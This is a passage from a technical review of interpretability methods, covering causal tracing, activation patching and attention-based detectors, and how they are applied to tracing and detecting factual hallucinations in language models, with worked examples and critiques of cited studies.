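A simplified case with only two possible answers shows why the measures differ. The probability of the right answer is then $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the logit difference. Suppose restoring a state adds 3 to $d$. If $d$ starts at −6, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.047. If $d$ starts at −1.5, it rises from 0.18 to 0.82. The same change in $d$ affects the probability most near the point where the answer flips, so an average of probability changes over many facts gives most weight to the prompts and states that get the model close to that point.

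Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.03. A logit difference has no such limit. It is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of both answers equally, such as a head that raises the logits of city names in general. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference over probability. However, the result depends on which wrong answer is chosen, since a component that separates "Seattle" from "Rome" may not separate it from "Portland".

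### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP or attention output at a time had almost no effect, so for their separate MLP and attention results they restored ten consecutive layers together. They plot the MLP peak of 6.6 points at layer 17, but it comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 as a group. The 8.7 points at layer 15 came from restoring a single hidden state, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring it also replaces everything that earlier layers added. A peak at layer 15 may therefore show where useful information has accumulated rather than where the model added it.

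Zhang and Nanda tested whether the effect of restoring a group of layers equals the sum of the layers' separate effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as that sum. The layers may produce part of the effect jointly, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, a sharp peak for a group does not mean that any one layer in it is decisive. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and restoring groups only if the separate effects are small.

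In *mixture-of-experts* models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which work together. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) first restored a whole layer's expert output at the last token, then the contribution of one expert.

In Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. One frequently used expert accounted for 0.46 of this, clearly more than the average for the layer's other active experts. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert that Lu and colleagues had selected contributed only 0.10, less than the other active expert. The pair that the model had actually used did better on average than other pairs.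 Restoring a whole layer can therefore help identify a single expert in one model but only a combination of experts in another.

### Restoring and damaging states

Researchers can also reverse the procedure by copying a corrupted state into the clean run. This tests whether the clean state is *necessary* for the answer, whereas restoring a clean state in the corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient* to bring the answer back. The two tests can give different results for the same state.

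Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two simple circuits. In the first, the answer requires both A and B. For example, an MLP might detect the Space Needle only if it receives "Space" from an attention head and "Needle" from its own token. In the second, either A or B is enough, as when two heads can each bring "Seattle" to the last token.

| Circuit | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Damage only A in the clean run |
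|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Answer lost |
| Needs either A or B | Answer restored | No effect, because B still works |

Causal tracing by restoring states would miss the attention head in the first circuit but find the MLP's output, which already combines the two words. Damaging states would miss both heads in the second circuit. A blank area on either kind of map is therefore weak evidence that the states there don't matter.

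The two tests can also give similar results. In LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo removed the MLP outputs at the last subject token in groups of ten layers. The groups whose removal did the most harm were largely the ones whose restoration helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. This makes it less likely that noise alone created the early site in those models.

### Self-repair

Later components can compensate for a damaged one. In the task with John and Mary, some *backup heads* copy the right name only after a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an estimate that such *self-repair* restores about 70% of the lost contribution. Disabling a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle" would then lower the logit by only 0.6, because later layers would replace the other 1.4.

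Self-repair weakens the evidence from both ablation and attention knockout. If blocking the path from "Needle" to "of" at layer 30 barely changes the answer, the path may be unimportant, or a head at layer 34 may have compensated. Blocking several layers at once, as Geva and colleagues did, reduces this problem but gives a less precise location. Researchers can also measure a head's direct contribution to the answer's logit before removing it. If that contribution is large but removing the head barely lowers the logit, later layers have probably compensated.

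### Cheaper approximations

Causal tracing requires many runs of the model. For an eight-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, testing 384 hidden states with ten samples of noise takes 3,840 restored runs. Testing every head or neuron takes far more. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change with a small change in each state:

$$\text{IE}(h) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}$$

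Here $y$ is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The researcher needs only the clean run, the corrupted run and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all states. The estimate assumes that $y$ changes linearly between the corrupted and clean states. It can be badly wrong for large changes, for instance if a neuron is inactive at the start and becomes active halfway.

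Evidence is mixed on how well gradients reproduce a causal map. Meng and colleagues tried *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over a series of intermediate inputs, and found scattered patterns without a clear early site. Park and Jo used a simpler score, the MLP output multiplied by its gradient, and its ranking of layers closely matched that of causal tracing, with correlations of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Part of the difference may be that Meng and colleagues showed individual facts, whereas Park and Jo averaged over many facts and grouped the layers. Gradients are most useful for narrowing a large search before the researcher tests the highest-scoring states by replacing them.

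### Patching one direction

Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything it encodes, so researchers sometimes replace only its component along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can create an illusion, in which the replacement changes the answer through a path the model does not normally use.

Consider a state with three numbers and an output $y$:

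$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Let $x$ be 1 for a prompt about the Space Needle and 0 for the corrupted prompt, and suppose the model's hidden state contains three numbers. The model normally gets its answer from the third number. The first number also varies with $x$ but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. The clean state $(1, 0, 1)$ has the component $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ along it, and the corrupted state $(0, 0, 0)$ has none. The patched state is therefore $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which gives the clean output, $y = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, without changing the third number. The first number detects the landmark, and the patch carries that signal into the second number, which does not affect the output in an ordinary run.

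Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in both the John-and-Mary task and factual recall. They did not reject the method altogether, and also presented a direction that earlier analysis of the network supported. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

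Although the disagreement over real networks remains, the toy example shows that a successful patch is not enough to identify the path a model normally uses. A researcher can check a direction by removing the part that cannot affect later layers. In the example, this leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, and patching along it does nothing because the second number is zero in both runs. Replacing the whole state avoids this particular problem because the third number also changes, but it loses the more precise location the direction seemed to offer.

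## How can causal tracing be used when the answer is wrong?

Causal tracing saves the states from a correct run, corrupts that run, and then repairs it with the saved states. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Portland", the uncorrupted run has no correct answer to restore. The researcher needs a second run that gives the right answer, and what they can learn from the traced states depends on where that run comes from.

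Not every error has a correct run to compare it with. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question from those that recur in any wording. If rephrasing corrects the answer, the model evidently has access to the fact. If the error recurs in any wording, a researcher has to create a correct run artificially, borrow one from another question, or use a method that doesn't need one.

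| Source of the correct run | What differs from the wrong run | Errors it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, with noise on the subject | Information about the subject | Errors that some noise happens to reverse |
| Same prompt, sampled again | The words drawn so far | Errors that alternate with right answers |
| Same question, reworded | The wording | Errors that depend on the wording |
| Similar question that the model answers correctly | The subject or the text | Most errors, but the correct run may answer a different question |
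| None | Nothing to compare | Any error, if the method can explain a single run or a set of prompts |

Patching the last token's final state always restores the correct answer, so it can't show where an error began, even with a good correct run. Patching earlier layers is more informative. Suppose the correct run comes from a reworded prompt, and copying its state at "Needle" after layer 10 leaves the answer wrong, while copying it after layer 20 corrects the answer. The difference must then come from what attention brings to "Needle" from earlier words in layers 11 to 20, since everything else at that token matches the correct run.

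### Errors of enrichment and extraction

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used noise to produce their correct runs. They reasoned that recall could go wrong either when MLPs enrich the subject or when attention heads extract the answer.

Their prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in queries such as "The capital city of France is". They kept about 80,000 that have a single right answer. For each prompt, they took the model's most probable capitalised word and counted it as wrong if the right answer didn't begin with it.

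To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to each layer's MLP output at the last subject token and recorded the correct answer's best rank. If the answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2, or 502 for the other models), they called the mistake an *extraction error*, because the model had apparently retrieved the fact but failed to select it. They called the rest *enrichment errors*.

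| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Enrichment, share of errors | Extraction, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The 1% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because one layer is enough. If a word's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% somewhere with probability

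$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.28$$

The ranks in neighbouring layers are probably correlated, which lowers this figure. But an MLP that promotes city names in general would raise "Seattle" too, without any recall of facts about the Space Needle, so some extraction errors may involve no recall of the fact. Failure to reach the threshold is better evidence, because the right answer reached it for the vast majority of prompts that the models answered correctly.

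Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J makes more enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge than the newer models. But Pythia answered slightly fewer prompts correctly than GPT-J and had less than half its share of enrichment errors, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The difference may instead arise because the logit lens decodes GPT-J's MLP outputs less well.

Yu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error without using the logit lens. They measured how closely the subject's input vector aligned with the vectors of the right and wrong answers. For extraction errors, the average alignment was 1.17 with the right answer and 1.69 with the wrong one. For enrichment errors, it was only 0.47 and 0.81. Extraction errors thus resemble the associated hallucinations of Cheang and colleagues, in which a strong link to the subject leads to the wrong fact. Yu and colleagues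 also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report is lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which indicates more certainty.

### A correct run made with noise

To test causes, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured its wrong answer $o'$ over the right answer $o$:

$$y = \log \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

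This measure is positive when the wrong answer is more probable than the right one. The study added noise to the subject's tokens, kept only the noise samples that made the model favour the right answer, and patched single MLP and attention outputs between the noisy run and the original one. It mapped the effects of MLP outputs at the last subject token and attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. Most of the large effects came from lower-layer MLPs for enrichment errors, and from upper-layer attention for extraction errors.

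However, the published method describes the patch in two incompatible ways. In the list of steps, the researchers put a state from the original, wrong run into the noisy run, which would test whether that state is enough to bring the error back. In the next paragraph, they overwrite a state in the wrong run with one from the truthful run, which would test whether the replacement removes the error. These tests can identify different places, as can restoring and damaging states in ordinary tracing.

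The rule for a truthful run is also inconsistent. The text requires the noisy run's log ratio to be below 1, but the right answer is more probable only when it is below 0. Suppose the original run gives "Portland" a probability of 0.40 and "Seattle" 0.20. The log ratio is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so this wrong run would already count as truthful. A threshold of 1 would make sense for the plain ratio, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

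A more basic problem is that noise can produce a truthful run without the model recalling the fact. With most information about the landmark gone, the model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.010 and "Portland" 0.006, perhaps because Seattle is the more common completion for such sentences. The log ratio is then about −0.51, which passes even the stricter test, although the noise has only removed whatever favoured "Portland" and the model has recalled nothing about the Space Needle.

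Patching from such a run can still show which states make the wrong answer more likely. It can't show which states failed to supply the right one, which matters more for an enrichment error. A better criterion would also require the right answer's own probability to rise.

The rates at which noise reversed each kind of error support this reading. Noise made the model favour the right answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors but only 14% for enrichment errors. If a wrong answer depends little on the subject, adding noise to the subject should have little effect. Because so few noise samples reversed enrichment errors, the map for these errors is based on a small and unusual selection of samples.

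### Repair by fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues then used their account to correct errors. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, adding two terms to the usual training loss:

$$-\sum_{l \in L_m} \log p_m^{(l)}(o) \;-\; \sum_{l \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(o)}{p_a^{(l)}(o')}$$

Here $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the probabilities obtained by applying the logit lens to the MLP and attention outputs of layer $l$. The first term trains a chosen range of MLP layers, $L_m$, to promote the right answer. The second trains a range of attention layers, $L_a$, to favour the right answer over the wrong one.

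The table shows accuracy on paraphrases of the training questions, which came from TruthfulQA and from Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries.

| Model | Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning | Natural Questions, added terms | TruthfulQA, ordinary fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 41.8% | 47.6% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Pythia | 37.9% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 45.9% |
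| GPT-J | 34.4% | 43.8% | 46.0% | 49.7% |

The added terms improved accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The models still correctly answered 89% to 96% of the questions they had originally got right, compared with 82% to 97% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Both methods train the model on the right answers, so the test measures how well a newly taught answer holds up when the wording changes. It doesn't show that the model already had the fact but failed to extract it. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers, since the extra training signals might help anywhere in the network. To test whether the location matters, a researcher would apply the same signals to other layers.

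### Two samples from one prompt

Sampling can supply a correct run without added noise. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model. On 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model gave the correct "Naypyidaw" three times and "Yangon" 17 times. Only four of these 27 prompts asked for ordinary facts like this one. Twelve contained a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, and eight concerned invented people, theories or other entities.

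The right and wrong runs are identical until the model samples its first word, so Akarlar patched states after that point. In the main test, Akarlar copied the newest token's state at one layer from a right run into a wrong one, or the reverse, and let the model continue. There were 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts.

| Intervention | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right state into wrong run, best layer (24) | Right answer | 33.3% |
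| Right state into wrong run, average of all layers | Right answer | 16.0% |
| State from a right run of a different prompt | Right answer | 12.5% |
| State from another wrong run of the same prompt | Right answer | 12.5% |
| No patch, new sample | Right answer | 10.4% |
| Wrong state into right run, best layer (20) | Wrong answer | 87.5% |
| Wrong state into right run, average of all layers | Wrong answer | 68.5% |

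Akarlar compares a wrong answer to a basin that a run enters easily and rarely leaves. The asymmetry is large, but the controls cover only one direction. Across all 27 prompts, ordinary sampling gave wrong answers 55% of the time and right ones 32%. If a patch merely disrupted a run and the model fell back on its usual answer, wrong answers would be more common in both directions. The missing control is to copy a state from one right run into another and count how often the answer becomes wrong.

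The individual percentages are also unstable. Copying a state from a right run into a wrong run at layer 20 after the first word had success rates of 20.8%, 29.2%, 12.5% and 33.3% in different experiments. The 87.5% rate for the reverse patch at layer 20 fell to 58.3% in another experiment. Such variation is unsurprising with 24 trials, but it weakens the claim that correction needs sustained intervention. That claim rests on a rise from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, and one patched step reached 33.3% in another experiment. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and notes that the study didn't correct for testing 28 layers.

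Same-prompt patching also can't detect anything the two runs share. The Myanmar prompt leads to "Yangon" 85% of the time, and whatever makes "Yangon" so likely is also present in the runs that answer correctly. A probe on the state before the first word predicted how often each prompt would produce a wrong answer (a correlation of 0.78), mostly by telling categories of prompt apart. The patches only measure what happens after the model has drawn a word, so, as Akarlar acknowledges, they show the consequences of the split between the two answers rather than its cause.

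Other attempts to correct a wrong run with states from a right one have been even less successful. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examined problems that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Replacing states with those from a correct chain of reasoning left accuracy at 35% and 33% for models with three and seven billion parameters, respectively. Two chains of reasoning may be at different stages at the same position, so a state from one may not fit the text of the other. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers from correct runs into incorrect ones and found no layer or group of layers that stood out for restoring the right word.

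### Known and unknown names

Correct runs are easier to find for contextual hallucinations, because researchers can change the text the model is given. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied errors in which models lost track of pairings stated earlier in the text, using cases the models handled properly as the correct runs. In three model families, late attention layers helped restore the right pairing, while late MLPs pushed towards a wrong one. In one test, repeating the pairings every 128 tokens raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 0% to 99.8%, so the model could use the information when it was closer.

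For facts about the world, the substitute can be a question about a better-known subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then copied states from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones.

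The patches showed the familiar route from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. However, a patch from a prompt about LeBron James into one about an invented player can only restore the answer about James. It shows how successful recall works but does not identify a state that would have held the invented player's birthplace.

The researchers therefore also looked for a signal that the model recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the hidden state at the end of each name into features, and measured how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities. The features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men".

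To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden states of chat models, some of which refuse questions they can't answer. They compared the added directions with ten random features. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals considerably. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

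The features also affected recall. Attention heads that extract facts attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for a known name, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. This suggests one way that failing to recognise a name could keep a model from recalling facts about the entity.

These interventions were strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state it changed. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard refusal phrases, so a reply could count as a refusal even if an answer followed.

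*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows why that distinction matters. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state towards refusal made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced the same proportion of complete refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the refusal-like openings became complete refusals when the push was larger in magnitude than the hidden state, but only 30% to 40% did with a smaller push. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The refusal direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, while the model's knowledge of the fact seems to lie elsewhere. The study found no single feature for wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B.

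### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces a single run of the model, so it doesn't require a correct run for comparison. Researchers first train a network of sparse features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They draw the strongest links as a graph from the words of the prompt to the model's next word.

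In 2025, researchers used these graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to unfamiliar names. When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model produced an apology for not finding a record of him. The question-and-answer format itself activated a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal appeared to be the default. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed these features, and the model's answer was "Basketball".

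The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features for Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. Inhibiting them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words expressing uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

They also traced an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strengthened the features for unknown names and "can't answer". The model may have recognised the name and suppressed its refusal, even though it couldn't recall a paper by him.

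This explains why the model answered at all, but it reveals much less about why the model chose that paper. The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads took information from particular words, because the method treats attention patterns as given. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to work. The researchers conclude that the graphs capture only part of the mechanism.

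### Components that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer more systematically, in ten models from five families. Their questions included some with no definite answer and some whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. They compared the model's highest logit for a token that begins an answer, $z_c$, with its highest logit for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure":

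$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

A positive $\Delta$ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. On average, $\Delta$ was positive or zero for 27% of unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each attention head and MLP by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, instead of patching in states from a correct run. They trained all the gates together to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then repeated the training while also pushing every gate toward 1, and again while pushing every gate toward 0. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted the push. A median of 5.2% of components met this criterion.

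The components that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a tendency to answer builds up through the network, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

In their ablations, removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected. But removing the answering components also turned abstentions into answers far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). This is partly because the training identifies components whose contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so an "answering" component may not always push towards an answer. Removing these components mainly damaged the model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of question.

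The gates don't require a correct run because the correct decision is known for each group of questions. They don't explain wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "Portland" for the location of the Space Needle. Nguyen and colleagues don't study these errors.

### Tracing an error to phrases in the prompt

Other methods look for the source of an error in the prompt instead of the network. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) searches for a *subsequence*, a set of words from the prompt in their original order but not necessarily adjacent, that produces the same wrong output in many prompts. In one example, the prompt describes a singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and gives the start of his name as "El". The model completes the name as "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film but wasn't born in New York.

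They define the association between a subsequence $s$ and a wrong output $o$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s \text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o)}$$

If the wrong output appears for 40% of prompts that contain the subsequence but only 2% of prompts overall, then $\Psi = \log 20 \approx 3.0$. Testing every prompt is impossible, so Sun and colleagues created 512 variants of the original prompt by randomly replacing words with similar ones. They started with single tokens and added one token at a time, keeping the 20 most promising subsequences at each step.

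To evaluate the method, they kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled in the rest in four ways, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by another language model, and measured how often the original wrong output reappeared. Across seven kinds of task, it reappeared in 46.5% of tests for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% for the smaller Olmo-7B. When they instead kept the tokens with the most attention, the figures were 19.8% and 24.0%. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the evaluation, because the search selects words that reproduce an error across prompts and the test measures the same property, whereas the attention scores describe only the original prompt.

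In another case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a research paper from only a link. It described a different paper, a famous one on the optimisation method Adam. Even after the researchers replaced the other words with random ones, fragments of the link could still trigger the same answer.

Because Olmo's training data is public, Sun and colleagues could search it for the origin of such associations. They counted how often documents that contained a triggering subsequence also contained the wrong output. This frequency had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the subsequence reproduced the error in the model, but a correlation can't show that those documents caused the errors. The method also doesn't examine hidden states, so it can't show how the model gets from the subsequence to the answer.

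## What do attention patterns show about an error?

Altering the prompt to find the words that trigger an error takes hundreds of runs. Attention weights seem to offer a faster method, because the model computes them in every ordinary run. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights for every token. When an answer is wrong, a researcher can check how much weight the heads gave to the supplied article, the name in the question or the model's own earlier words.

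Measures built from attention weights detect many errors, especially when the model was given a source text. They are weaker evidence of where an error began, because a large weight does not always have a large effect on the answer.

### From weights to a score

Chuang and colleagues built their detector, Lookback Lens, on a measure they call the *lookback ratio*. For one head at one step, let $A_c$ be the average weight per token of the supplied text and $A_n$ the average weight per token the model has already generated. The ratio is

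$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_c}{A_c + A_n}$$

Suppose the supplied text is "Mara opened the bakery in 1987." and the model has so far written "She opened it in". One head might have these weights at the next step:

| Supplied text | Weight | Reply so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.05 | She | 0.06 |
| opened | 0.04 | opened | 0.08 |
| the | 0.02 | it | 0.10 |
| bakery | 0.10 | in | 0.20 |
| in | 0.03 | | |
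| 1987 | 0.30 | | |
| full stop | 0.02 | | |

The seven supplied tokens have a total weight of 0.56, or 0.08 on average. The four generated tokens have a total of 0.44, or 0.11 on average. The lookback ratio is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.11), or about 0.42, even though more than half of the weight is on the supplied text. A head that weighted all eleven tokens equally would score 0.5.

The ratio is sensitive to length because it uses averages. Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its weight on a 700-token article and 0.1 on the reply. The ratio is about 0.05 when the reply has four tokens and 0.56 when it has 100.

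In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) sum the weights on the passage, which gives 0.56 in the bakery example. This sum tends to fall as the reply grows and more tokens compete for the weight, so they also give their detector the passage's share of the total length. They tried measures of how the weight is spread as well, such as entropy. A head with 0.8 on one passage token and a head with 0.2 on each of four both have a sum of 0.8, but their entropies are 0.72 and 2.32 bits if the remaining 0.2 counts as one more item.

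Matys and colleagues also point out that the attention weights used to predict a word exist before the model samples it, so they are identical whether the model then writes "1987" or "1978". They suggest describing a word by the weights from the next step, when the word is part of the input. *LEMON* (2026), on monitoring new models for misbehaviour, describes the lookback ratio using the step that produces the word. Either step may work for detection, but only the earlier one can reveal a cause.

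A weight from a single layer also leaves out what happened in the layers below. By layer 20, the state at "in" may contain information that heads brought there from "1987", so a head can obtain the date by putting its weight on "in". *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows such indirect routes by multiplying the weights of successive layers:

$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(l)} + I\right) R^{(l-1)}$$

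Here $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents what each token carries over from the previous layer. Suppose the current token gives "in" a weight of 0.6, and in the layer below "in" gave "1987" a weight of 0.5. Each weight is halved, so this route adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the rollout weight on "1987". The factor of one half is a convention, and the real balance between new and carried-over information varies from token to token.

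Other methods treat the table of attention weights as a graph, with tokens as points and strong weights as links. *Spectral* measures use the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise a matrix. In a decoder-only model, no token can attend to a later one, so all entries above the diagonal are zero, which makes the eigenvalues equal to the diagonal entries. For a single head, these are each token's attention weight on itself.

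### Errors about a supplied text

Chuang and colleagues tested the lookback ratio on Llama-2-7B-Chat's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions based on supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the false phrases and judged only 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on all 1,024 averages.

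The table gives AUROCs for this detector and for a similar one that reads the hidden state at layer 28. The detectors scored phrases with boundaries already marked in the first two columns of results, and every run of eight tokens in the last two. The second setup is closer to practical use, where nobody marks the suspect phrase in advance.

| Training and test | Marked phrases, lookback | Marked phrases, hidden state | Eight tokens, lookback | Eight tokens, hidden state |
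|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries only | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions, then summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries, then questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On eight-token spans, the hidden-state detector did much better than the lookback detector when trained and tested on the same task, but worse on a new task, evidently because it had learned more that was specific to its training texts. The lookback detector's AUROC on the new task was still modest, at 0.66.

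In the detector's weights, a high lookback ratio predicted a correct phrase for some heads and a false one for others, so more attention to the source does not always go with fewer errors. A detector restricted to 100 heads of either sort reached only 0.73 to 0.75 on marked phrases from the other task, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for the 100 most important heads of both sorts. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the first sort keeps the reply close to the source and the second keeps it consistent with itself, but they did not test this by changing any heads. Layers 13 to 20 were the most useful, but no group of four layers matched the full set.

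The lookback ratio did less well in later tests. Matys and colleagues retrained the detector with their own prompt and compared it with the plain sum of attention weights on the passage. Their sum excludes the instructions and the question, which Lookback Lens counts as supplied text. The scores below are for eight-token spans generated by Llama-2-7B-Chat, and each detector was tested on a task it had not been trained on.

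| Detector | Questions to XSum summaries | Questions to CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Summaries to HotPotQA questions | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Passage sum, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| Passage sum, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

When trained on summaries and tested on questions, the lookback detector was close to guessing, and the passage sum was clearly better. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the passage sum's advantage depended on using about half of the heads. With all heads, it did worse than the lookback ratio on XSum. The scores with selected heads are probably somewhat too high, because Matys and colleagues report the selection method that did best on the test sets.

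The passage sum did best on Gemma 2, while a measure of how far each head departs from its layer's average did best on Llama 3.1 and Phi 3.5. In most of the models and datasets, most heads gave the passage more weight in correct text than in false text. But many programs now use FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that doesn't output the weights, so none of these detectors can run on them without changes.

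*The Map of Misbelief* compares attention with methods that sample several answers, testing six models on contextual and factual errors separately. When models had to answer from a text that contradicted itself or lacked the answer, they tended to give much the same wrong reply each time. This left little variation for semantic entropy, the sampling method of Farquhar and colleagues, to detect. On contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.722 for a score that includes average attention to the input. Semantic entropy did best on factual errors.

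It is doubtful how much of the 0.722 comes from attention to the passage. The score passes confidence from each word of the reply to the next:

$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1 - \alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of word $t$, $a_t$ is the attention measure and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. An average weight over $m$ input tokens can't exceed $1/m$, so with a 200-token passage $a_t$ is at most 0.005, and the second term hardly matters unless the word was very improbable. Replacing attention to the passage with attention to the previous word of the reply gave 0.709, almost as good. Perplexity, which uses only the words' probabilities, scored 0.504, so some part of the method improves the score a great deal, but the results don't show that it is attention to the passage. The researchers also tuned $\alpha$ on the benchmarks used for the comparison.

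### Errors about the world

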